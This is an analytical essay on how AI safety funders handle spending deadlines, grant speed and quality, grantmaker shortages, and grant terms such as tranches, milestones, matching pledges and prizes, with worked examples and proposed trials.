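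## Do funders face spending deadlines of their own?

Some grant deadlines exist because the funder has a deadline of its own. DSIT's March 31 deadline, for example, comes from the government's financial year. Private donors have looser legal deadlines, but many who fund AI safety expect their money to do much less good once transformative AI arrives.

### Aid money at the end of the fiscal year

*December Fever in Public Finance* (Eichenauer, 2020) used daily data on 27 OECD countries' discretionary contributions to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013. Contributions rose at the end of each country's own fiscal year. Most of these fiscal years end on December 31, but those of Britain, Canada and Japan end in March, those of Australia and New Zealand in June, and that of the United States in September, so the season can't explain the increase.

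Eichenauer estimated in a 2016 draft that contributions were about eighteen times as high in the last month of the fiscal year as in other months. This greatly overstates the increase in dollars. The estimate uses logarithms and includes months when a country gave nothing, and a rise from nothing to a modest sum is enormous on a logarithmic scale. The draft's averages imply that a country gave about $87 million in the last quarter, 67% more than the $52 million it gave in each of the others.

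Countries with better administration had smaller spikes, perhaps because their ministries kept better track of what they had left. But the draft found clear spikes in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which are generally considered well run. Britain had no spike on average. Eichenauer suggests that carryover may be the reason, although Baumann found that carryover hadn't ended the year-end rush in British spending generally. The 2020 version adds that unexpected demands during the year reduced year-end giving, which fits Liebman and Mahoney's emergency-saving theory.

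The rush may do little harm here, because much of the money goes into trust funds, which the World Bank can hold for years until a suitable project is ready. The donor can therefore meet its deadline before a project is chosen. An AI safety funder with money left in March could do the same by paying into a pooled fund, if its accounting rules allow it to pay before anyone needs the money.

### The 5% rule for foundations

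US private foundations must pay out about 5% of the value of their investments each year. A foundation whose investments averaged $1 billion in 2025 has until the end of 2026 to distribute about $50 million. If it falls short, it owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, and a further 100% if it still doesn't pay the money out. A grant counts toward the requirement only once the foundation pays it, so a foundation that is behind in December has a reason to pay a three-year grant upfront.

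This deadline is much looser than a government's. The foundation keeps the other 95% of its money, and if it pays out more than it has to, it can count the excess toward its required payouts over the next five years. A foundation that is rapidly increasing its giving will rarely need to worry about the rule.

Federal law sets no such deadline for donor-advised funds. A donor puts money or shares into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. Some of the charities that run these accounts set their own rules on timing. A private foundation can usually meet its 5% requirement by paying into one of these accounts, so it can satisfy the law before any working charity receives any of the money.

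Some funders create their own deadlines by announcing targets. The OpenAI Foundation planned to invest more than $1 billion within a year. The Astralis Foundation had raised or directed over $60 million by August 2026 and aimed for about $100 million by December. A grantmaker who is short of a target in December may be tempted to approve a weak proposal. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation's target counts grant agreements rather than payments, so grantees at least don't have to spend the money quickly.

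### Transformative AI as a deadline

Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it was speeding up its AI grants mainly because transformative AI and a wave of new donors may both arrive soon. Organizations take time to grow, so those funded now will be able to do more when AI becomes more dangerous and will be ready to use the new donors' money well.

Missing this deadline destroys value, whereas missing the end of a fiscal year moves money to someone else. Nobody can use money to prevent a disaster that has already happened. Hurrying to spend it can therefore be right for everyone, not only for the organization holding the money.

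Suppose a funder could invest a dollar for two years and earn 20%. There is a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes the dollar useless, and new donors will by then have funded the best projects, so each dollar does 20% less good. A dollar held for two years is worth

1.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.72,

compared with 1 for a dollar granted now. The funder should wait only if it expects to learn enough in two years to choose grants that are at least 39% better.

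Donors with shares in AI companies may reach a different answer. If their shares double in two years, the same calculation gives 1.2, so waiting is better even if they learn nothing. But the shares are most likely to double if AI advances quickly, which is also when money given late is most likely to be useless. Treating the two as independent therefore overstates the value of waiting.

Grantees also take a risk if they act on Coefficient's argument about new donors, because Coefficient says it doesn't know how much new money will come or when. If organizations expand to prepare for money that never arrives, they will have salaries they can't pay. Coefficient could reduce this risk by telling grantees how much of their larger budgets it is prepared to keep funding by itself.

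### What faster giving looks like

Coefficient now makes larger grants and decides on them faster. Most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after first talking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

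Its main donors want to move faster too. GiveWell reports that Good Ventures wishes to spend its assets more quickly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its main round in 2026 would distribute $14 million to $28 million. It ended up recommending $63 million, though it did not give the money quickly. Two of the round's three tracks had themes: Freedom, for work against concentrated authority, and Fairness, for uses of AI that help disempowered people.

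| Track | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10M–$20M | $13.5M |
| Freedom | $2M–$4M | $31.2M |
| Fairness | $2M–$4M | $8.0M |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | None | $10.4M |
| Total | $14M–$28M | $63.1M |

The total exceeded the estimate partly because Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder, but Tallinn's share alone was above the top of the estimate. Compared with 2025, the number of grants rose by 31%, to 115, and the average grant rose by about 41%, to $549,000.

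The round had the same twelve evaluators that the fund had planned for a much smaller sum. The larger sum needn't make their judgments worse, since an application takes as long to read whether the applicant gets $200,000 or $500,000. But the head of the company that runs the process acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and said that some recommended grants never went ahead. Since a round takes six to eight months, these problems suggest a complicated process more than haste.

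At the other extreme, BlueDot takes five days on average to answer requests for up to $20,000. The Transformative AI Fund, which typically grants $10,000 to $150,000, says it takes six to eight weeks.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient estimated that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move over $30 million in the first year. He wrote that hiring one fewer person usually means those millions sit in an account for another year. Coefficient had also closed a call for proposals to give its staff more time to find founders for organizations it thought were missing.

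Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was unconvinced. He named five organizations that could absorb another $10 million and asked why Coefficient needed more staff to fund them. Muehlhauser replied that good organizations can have funding gaps because they want money from other donors, because the work that more money would fund falls below Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to look at them again. Only the last reason involves a shortage of grantmakers, and Muehlhauser didn't say how common it was.

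Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes grants, estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, which sounded manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the count of workers was probably too low and that the ratio leaves out much of the job, which is bringing in people who don't yet work on AI safety. That reply is fair if the new organizations turn out to be good, but the ratio is more informative if grantmakers mostly renew grants to organizations they know.

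Workloads vary widely between funders. Manifund's estimates imply that in 2026 Coefficient will give about $13 million for each full-time worker, including support staff, and the Transformative AI Fund will give $4 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with about one full-time worker, will give $40 million.

Funders, like their grantees, have difficulty growing quickly. Muehlhauser says recent graduates have done well as grantmakers, but Coefficient can hire only a limited number before it needs more managers. In September 2026 Coefficient said it was hiring aggressively, but by mid-October its careers page listed no open roles. It may have been between hiring rounds, or it may already have had as many new people as it could train.

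### Has the quality of grants fallen?

The main evidence that increased spending hasn't made grants less effective comes from *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 and judged that impact per dollar had stayed "about the same". Coefficient Giving later gave the totals as $46 million and $157 million, with more than 200 grants in 2025.

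This could well be true, because a new grantmaker can open up a new area instead of funding lower-ranked applications from the same pool. A colleague said that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Mendel also says that Jason Gross asked for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million instead, and they then founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

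But the team was judging its own choices less than two years after making the earliest of them, when much of the research had yet to produce results. It had also grown from one grant investigator to three. Each handled about $47 million in 2025, not much more than the $40 million that one investigator would have handled in 2024. The comparison therefore suggests that a bigger team can give more without lowering its standards. It doesn't cover 2026, when Coefficient shortened its investigations so that each grantmaker could handle more grants.

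Julian Hazell, whom Coefficient had earlier hired as a grantmaker, wrote in June 2026 of a subjective impression that AI safety funders were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. Less rigor isn't necessarily a mistake, since the old investigations may have been longer than necessary.

Critics of hasty giving also worry about herding. An evaluator with little time may favor polished proposals and organizations that other funders already support. Suppose half of all proposals are good and each funder judges a proposal correctly 70% of the time. If two funders independently approve a proposal, the chance that it is good is 84%. If the second funder copies the first, the chance is 70%, the same as after one approval, but the organization now has two grants and looks like a safer choice to a third funder.

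The best evidence on the value of preparation comes from development banks. Kilby (2015), in *Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes*, found that World Bank projects with longer preparation were more likely to earn satisfactory ratings. Difficult projects may need more preparation, so Kilby used only differences in preparation time that came from politics. Devpolicy's *The political economy of project preparation* (2013) describes related work by Kilby, which found that preparation could be 25%, or 126 days, shorter for countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations.

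Those figures imply a normal preparation time of about 500 days. Cutting that to a year is very different from cutting a two-month process to 12 days, and a bank planning a dam has more to check than a funder paying salaries. Kilby's result is a reason to think preparation can matter, but it can't show how much is enough for an AI safety funder.

*Organisational Efficiency or Bureaucratic Quagmire*, a study of the Inter-American Development Bank, found that projects performed better if their logic and economic analysis had scored well before approval. Scores for plans to monitor the project and assess its impact made little difference. The study measured whether projects kept to schedule and budget, not whether they did good. Still, a funder in a hurry should probably discuss with the grantee why the work would reduce risk, and drop some of the paperwork about how the grantee will measure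 its effects.

### How to find out

Comparing fast grants with slow ones would be misleading. Coefficient moves fastest on clearly good proposals, so its fast grants could turn out better even if haste did harm. To measure the effect of haste, a funder could randomly assign proposals it is unsure about to a quick or a full review.

Comparing the failure rates of fully reviewed and quickly reviewed grants would take a long time. If 20% of the fully reviewed grants and 30% of the quickly reviewed ones failed, the funder would need nearly 300 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and Coefficient's technical team made just over 200 grants in all of 2025.

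Reviewing old decisions would be quicker. A funder could give 40 recent proposals, including some it rejected, to outside researchers who don't know what it decided, and ask them to investigate each one fully. If the researchers would reverse two of the 40 decisions, the quick reviews are probably good enough. If they would reverse 15, either the reviews are too shallow or experts disagree so much that longer reviews wouldn't help. Having two researchers assess each proposal separately would show how much experts disagree. To test for herding, grantmakers could record their opinion of an applicant before they learn who else has funded it.

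### A hasty grant or a late one?

A late grant to a good project wastes time, and a hasty grant to a poor one wastes money. Suppose a funder is about to make 100 grants of $1 million each. Eighty would each produce $1.5 million of value, and the other 20 only $0.2 million. Three more months of review would catch half of the poor ones, and the funder could use that money elsewhere at a dollar of value per dollar. The review would gain

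10 × ($1 million − $0.2 million) = $8 million.

It would also delay the 80 good projects, which are worth $120 million in total. If their work is useful only until transformative AI arrives, a three-month delay takes away three months of whatever time is left.

| Time until transformative AI | Cost of a three-month delay | Gain from the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $15M | $8M |
| 4 years | $7.5M | $8M |
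| 10 years | $3M | $8M |

With four years left, the two options are almost equally good. But if a shortage of grantmakers would leave the money idle for a whole year, the delay would cost $30 million, so the funder should make the hasty grants.

A review is worth more if it can prevent serious harm. If one of the ten poor grants the review would catch did $10 million of damage, the gain from the review would rise to about $18 million, making it worthwhile even with two years left. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post cited Coefficient's old grant to OpenAI as one that looks terrible in hindsight, but didn't blame haste. Funders should therefore save their longest reviews for grants that could do damage, such as those that might speed up dangerous AI research, rather than simply for the largest ones.

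A funder can also pay for the first few months quickly and finish its review while the work begins. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something like this with Speculation Grants. About 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, and most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. The fund then decides in its slower main round whether to give more. But people may leave secure jobs because of the first grant, which makes it harder for the funder to refuse a second.

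## Which grant terms suit which organizations?

After choosing an organization, a funder still has to decide how to pay it. Suppose the funder wants to give a research group $12 million over three years and is considering three sets of terms.

With yearly grants, the group receives $4 million each January, returns whatever it hasn't spent by December, and applies again. With upfront general support, it receives all $12 million at the start and keeps what it doesn't spend.

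With tranches, the funder commits to three years and pays $4 million at the start of each. The first payment includes a $1 million closing reserve, which the group can spend on ordinary work only after it has secured its next grant. The group may carry over up to $800,000 a year, and the funder deducts anything above that from the next payment. The funder may stop paying only if an outside reviewer chosen by both sides agrees that the work no longer makes sense.

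If growth succeeds, the group can use $3 million well in the first year, $4 million in the second and $5 million in the third. If hiring stalls, it can use only $2 million a year well. If a new kind of AI model makes the research question obsolete after one year, the group will have spent $3 million and would need another $1 million to close in an orderly way.

| Future | Terms | Spent | Still held | Returned or never paid | Who bears the risk |
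|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth succeeds | Yearly | $11M | $0 | $1M | Group, which is $1M short in year three |
| | Upfront | $12M | $0 | $0 | No loss |
| | Tranches | $12M | $0 | $0 | No loss, but the closing reserve is gone |
| Hiring stalls | Yearly | $6M | $0 | $6M | Group, whose next grant shrinks |
| | Upfront | $6M | $6M | $0 | Funder |
| | Tranches | $6M | $1.8M | $4.2M | Shared |
| Question obsolete | Yearly | $3M | $0 | $9M | Staff, who get no severance |
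| | Upfront | $3M | $9M | $0 | Funder |
| | Tranches | $4M | $0 | $8M | Funder, which pays for the closure |

To compare the terms, suppose a dollar produces $1.50 of value if the group uses it well, $1 if the group returns it, 80 cents if the group still holds it after hiring stalls, and 30 cents if the group holds it for an obsolete question. Money spent on the first year's work on that question and on the closure produces nothing. Growth succeeds 50% of the time, hiring stalls 30% of the time, and the question becomes obsolete 20% of the time. With yearly grants, growth succeeds 40% of the time and hiring stalls 40% of the time, because good candidates turn down jobs with one year of funding.

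| Terms | Growth succeeds | Hiring stalls | Question obsolete | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | $17.5M | $15.0M | $9.0M | $14.8M |
| Upfront | $18.0M | $13.8M | $2.7M | $13.7M |
| Tranches | $18.0M | $14.6M | $8.0M | $15.0M |

Yearly grants do almost as well as tranches here, but only because the group returns its leftover money each December. If it instead spent that money on things worth 30 cents per dollar, the average for yearly grants would fall to $12.7 million, less than upfront payment produces.

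Upfront payment does worst in the table because the group spends $9 million on a dead question. If the group instead found a new question as good as the old one, the upfront average would rise to $15.8 million. Tranches would do equally well if the funder also saw the merit of the new question and kept paying. So upfront payment is the better choice for a group that knows more than its funder about what to work on next.

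### Payment by milestone

The tranches in this example arrive on fixed dates. A funder can instead release each one when the group reaches a milestone, such as publishing a benchmark or hiring a research director.

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, often pay in stages. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) studied the contracts for 464 investment rounds in 290 German firms. Investors paid in stages in 70% of cases. Of those, 59% used separate rounds, in which the two sides negotiate each payment when the company needs it. Another 17% used only milestones written into the first contract, and 24% combined the two.

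Under a milestone contract, the investor must pay if the company reaches a target, such as a level of revenue, a patent filing or a prototype. If the company misses it, the investor owes nothing, and the two sides can negotiate new terms or part ways.

The duty to pay protects the company from what economists call hold-up. Without it, an investor could wait until the company had nearly run out of money and then demand better terms. Bienz and Hirsch (2011), the published version of the study, found that contracts spelled out the conditions for future funding more fully when the firm had no good alternative source of finance. A grantmaker could hold up a research group in the same way, by asking for a change of direction just before the next payment.

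A grantee usually knows best which milestones are meaningful, but it also knows which are easy to reach. A funder could let the grantee propose milestones and then ask an outside researcher whether a weak team could reach them.

Suppose half of all teams are good, and that good teams reach a milestone 80% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time. A team that reaches it then has a 67% chance of being good, and a team that misses it has a 25% chance. If weak teams learn to reach it 70% of the time without improving their work, those chances become 53% and 40%, and the funder learns very little from the milestone.

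A group can game a milestone by splitting one paper into three or releasing an unfinished dataset on the due date. It can also hire someone it would otherwise have turned down, and Resolution's hiring targets may create that temptation. Bienz and Hirsch cite a model by Cornelli and Yosha in which entrepreneurs make their results look better to avoid losing funding, and note that such "window dressing" is more likely when the information is soft. Information is softest at the firms where staging would otherwise help most.

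Even an honest group can end up working toward the wrong milestone. In *Milestone Based Investing*, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson argues that young companies often discover they agreed to the wrong milestones, and must then renegotiate or pursue a useless goal to get the money. He recommends smaller, more frequent rounds, with the first funding about 12 months and later ones funding 18 and then 24. Several readers objected that constant fundraising would distract founders from building the company.

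Many investors still use milestones. In *Milestone Money*, Kapen (2025) reports that the US National Venture Capital Association added them to its model stock purchase agreement in October 2025, and takes this as recognition of how common they have become.

If funding stopped automatically when a group missed a milestone, one good team in five would lose its grant in the example above. It would be better for the funder to pay for three more months while an outside reviewer finds out why the group missed the milestone. If the group missed it because it found a more important problem, the funder should change the milestone.

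### Does the venture capital evidence transfer?

*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied 794 companies and found that investors checked on them more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research. If a company fails, its investors can sell its equipment but not its unfinished ideas. AI safety groups' assets are mostly people and ideas, so the same reasoning would favor funding them in short stages.

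Grantmakers have good reasons not to copy the investors, though. The study shows how investors behave, but not whether frequent checks made companies more successful. Investors can also judge a company's progress partly by its sales and the price other investors will pay for its shares. A company that one investor drops can look for another, while an AI safety group may depend on a single funder for most of its budget.

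Research agencies offer less evidence on whether milestones work. DSIT ties payments for Alignment Project work to milestones, which shows that an agency can run such a system but not that it improves the research. The success of the Howard Hughes scientists, who could keep their funding despite weak early results, is some evidence against strict early targets.

A 2026 proposal for AI safety suggests milestones mainly for larger grants. The funder would pay for an organization's initial growth, then pay for more expansion only after concrete signs that it could use the money well. Those signs might include research output, recruitment or technical progress. The milestones are meant to keep funders from paying for an organization's whole plan based on its promise and reputation, with no natural point to reconsider.

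That makes sense for expansion, but some of the proposed signs are better than others. Recruitment shows that an organization can spend money, but it doesn't show whether the new hires are working out. The funder should also keep paying for the existing team if the expansion goes badly, or a failed attempt to grow could destroy a good small group.

### Small grants first

AI safety funders already use a looser form of staging: they make a small, fast grant first, then a larger one if the work goes well. The publication ChinaTalk ran on $35,000 a year when it received $38,000 from two of Manifund's regrantors, people who choose grants with other donors' money. According to *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), this was its first outside funding, and it let the founder spend less time on paid consulting. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and support from larger funders, including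 Coefficient Giving. Manifund chose to tell this success story, so it doesn't show how often small grants succeed.

Coefficient Giving has built similar steps into Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new AI safety organizations. A founder can receive $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization over 18 to 36 months. If the idea is going well after three months, founders can apply for the second grant without waiting for the first to end. This gives them less reason to spend the first grant on schedule, and they don't have to predict their milestones before they have tested the idea.

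The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) links its small and large grants more formally. It guarantees a place in its main round only to applicants that have already received a Speculation Grant, its faster type of grant. It then subtracts the Speculation Grant from whatever the main round recommends (SFF, 2025). An organization that has received $50,000 gets another $70,000 if the main round recommends $120,000, but keeps the whole $50,000 if the recommendation is only $30,000.

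The grant's results also affect the budget of the person who approved it, whom SFF calls a speculator. In SFF's example, a speculator with a budget of $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The main round's evaluators later judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best use. If the funder has decided to refill budgets at three times that value, the speculator receives $99,000, for a new budget of $249,000. If the evaluators had valued the grant at only $10,000, the new budget would have been $180,000. SFF leaves the speculator's own opinion out of the evaluation.

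This rewards speculators for predicting how the main round's evaluators will judge a grant, so a speculator who makes an unusual bet that the evaluators don't understand will lose budget even if the bet is right. Still, few other funders check their grantmakers' decisions at all.

By the time SFF (2025) announced that year's recommendations, it had already paid $6.15 million of them as Speculation Grants. It had also paid seven of the recommended organizations a total of $590,000 more than their final recommendations, or about 9% of the two amounts combined. This figure leaves out any organization that received a Speculation Grant but no recommendation, so the share of money that the evaluators wouldn't have approved may be higher.

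### Matching pledges and prizes

A matching pledge pays an organization only as it raises money from other donors. In 2025, SFF recommended $34.3 million, including $9.7 million in matching pledges. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants choose how much they want as an ordinary grant and how many dollars SFF should pay for each dollar they raise, and that SFF favors applicants that accept matching.

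For example, an organization might ask for $35,000 outright and two dollars for each dollar it raises, up to $50,000 in donations. If SFF recommends $100,000, the organization receives $35,000 and can claim the other $65,000 by raising $32,500. If it raises nothing, it loses the $65,000.

Matching can help an organization find new supporters, especially because the organization can exclude its regular large donors from the match. But SFF also counts donations promised before the pledge, provided the money arrives afterwards. Those donations would probably have come anyway, so the total an organization raises overstates how much new money the pledge attracted.

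Prizes shift even more risk to the people doing the work. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition drew nearly 100 entries for new safety benchmarks and gave $250,000 to eight winners, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. If an average entry took 100 hours of work worth $100 an hour, the entrants did about $1 million worth of work. The funder paid about a quarter of that in prizes and had a wide choice of benchmarks, while more than 90% of the teams received no prize money.

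OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and judges can easily verify a solution. Policy research is therefore a poor candidate, while a device that lets a data center run AI models but not train new ones is a good candidate because engineers can specify and test it. Prizes also discourage teams from sharing early results and exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied that prize organizers underestimate the work of finding entrants and overestimate the importance of a large sum.

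A funder can pay some of the costs in advance and award a prize only for success. Manifund reports that SFF is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, and will also consider grants to groups preparing such inspections.

### What each condition costs

Nobody seems to have measured how much staff time grant conditions require, though some funders say how long their forms take. BlueDot, for example, estimates 15 minutes for a grant of up to $20,000 and 45 minutes for a larger one. The hours below are guesses for a group receiving $4 million a year.

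| Condition | Grantee's hours per year | Funder's hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal | 150 | 40 |
| One milestone | 30 | 15 |
| Monthly claims for past costs | 100 | 50 |
| Carryover with permission | 10 | 5 |
| Automatic carryover | 2 | 1 |
| Closing reserve | 8 | 4 |
| Matching pledge | 60, plus fundraising | 20 |

Checking a milestone may cost more in the funder's time than in the grantee's. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker moves over $30 million in a year, or about $17,000 per working hour. Spending 15 hours on a check would delay about $250,000 in other grants. If a year's delay costs those grants a tenth of their value, the funder's time costs about $25,000. The grantee's 30 hours, at $100 an hour, add $3,000.

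Suppose that checking a milestone costs about $28,000 and that stopping a poor tranche saves half of its value. A check before a $4 million tranche could then save $2 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of catching a poor tranche is above 1.4%. Before a $100,000 tranche, the chance would have to be above 56%. Funders should therefore keep milestones for large payments and pay small grants all at once. If grantmakers' time isn't the main constraint, checks cost less and milestones make sense for somewhat smaller grants too.

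### Terms for four kinds of organization

A new team should usually get 6 to 12 months of general support with no milestones, because its first plan will probably change. The funder can limit its losses by keeping the grant small. The funder should also invite the team to ask for more money as soon as it has results to show, and let it spend the last month's money on shutting down if the idea fails.

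For a proven research group, three years of upfront general support is a good default. The group has shown that it can choose its own questions, and the funder saves the time it would have spent on reviews. If the group plans to triple in size, the funder could pay for the existing team upfront and for the expansion in tranches.

A restricted grant with one or two milestones that an outsider can verify suits a time-limited project, such as building a dataset. Unspent money should carry over automatically, since projects often run late for reasons unrelated to quality. The last tranche should include money for documentation and for handing the dataset to whoever will maintain it. Otherwise the team may run out of money before the dataset is useful to anyone else.

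An organization with one dominant funder most needs protection from hold-up. Coefficient Giving, for example, is paying for Kairos's expansion, and Kairos credits it with "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. That advice may be excellent, but an organization in this position would find it hard to refuse. The grant should state in advance what would stop a payment and name an outside reviewer. The funder should also decide on renewal at least six months before the money runs out, and the organization should hold its closing reserve in its own account. Matching pledges from a second funder could help the organization find other donors, as long as the main funder's money doesn't count toward the match.

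### Testing the terms

A funder could test carryover and closing terms at little cost by choosing its grantees as usual and then assigning the terms at random, so that the terms couldn't affect who was funded. Half of the grantees would have to return unspent money at the end of the grant, and the other half could keep it for another year. Separately, a random half would receive two months' pay if they stopped early and returned the rest of the money. Each grant would have one of four combinations of terms, so the same grants would test both ideas.

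The funder should record each grantee's monthly spending, how much money it returned, and whether the project stopped early. Six months after the grant ends, the funder should ask which late purchases the grantee has used. Two outside researchers who don't know the grant terms could rate the work. The staff who decide on renewals shouldn't see the terms either. The funder should publish its planned comparisons before the first grant begins.

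The number of grants needed depends on how large an effect the funder wants to detect.

| Outcome | Without the new term | With it | Grants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month's spending is over twice the monthly average | 30% | 15% | About 240 |
| Project stops early | 5% | 10% | About 860 |
| Average quality rating | Baseline | 0.2 standard deviations higher | About 780 |

These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Year-end spending is therefore much easier to test than whether closing terms change decisions or whether carryover improves the work.

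BlueDot makes enough grants for such a trial. It had made 1,181 Rapid Grants by November 1, but they average only about $3,000, so recipients have little to carry over and nothing to close. Its career transition grants average about $59,000. BlueDot was recently making about 190 of these a year, so a trial of 240 grants would take 15 months, but a trial of 860 would take more than four years. If Manifund, which funds about 200 projects a year, also joined, the larger trial would take just over two years.

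Career grants go to individuals, so their results would be weak evidence of how a 50-person institute decides to close. Coefficient Giving's technical team makes just over 200 grants a year, many of them to organizations, and could run the year-end spending test in about 14 months. It may not want to randomize the terms of a $70 million grant, but it could include every grant below $2 million.

Rating the work would be the main added expense. If two researchers each rated 240 projects and spent an hour on each one, they would need 480 hours, which would cost about $48,000 at $100 an hour. For BlueDot's career grants, that is about 0.3% of the $14 million the trial would cover. A funder could also ask 30 grantees and their grantmakers to log the hours they spend on each condition, and use those figures to replace the guesses in the table of staff costs.
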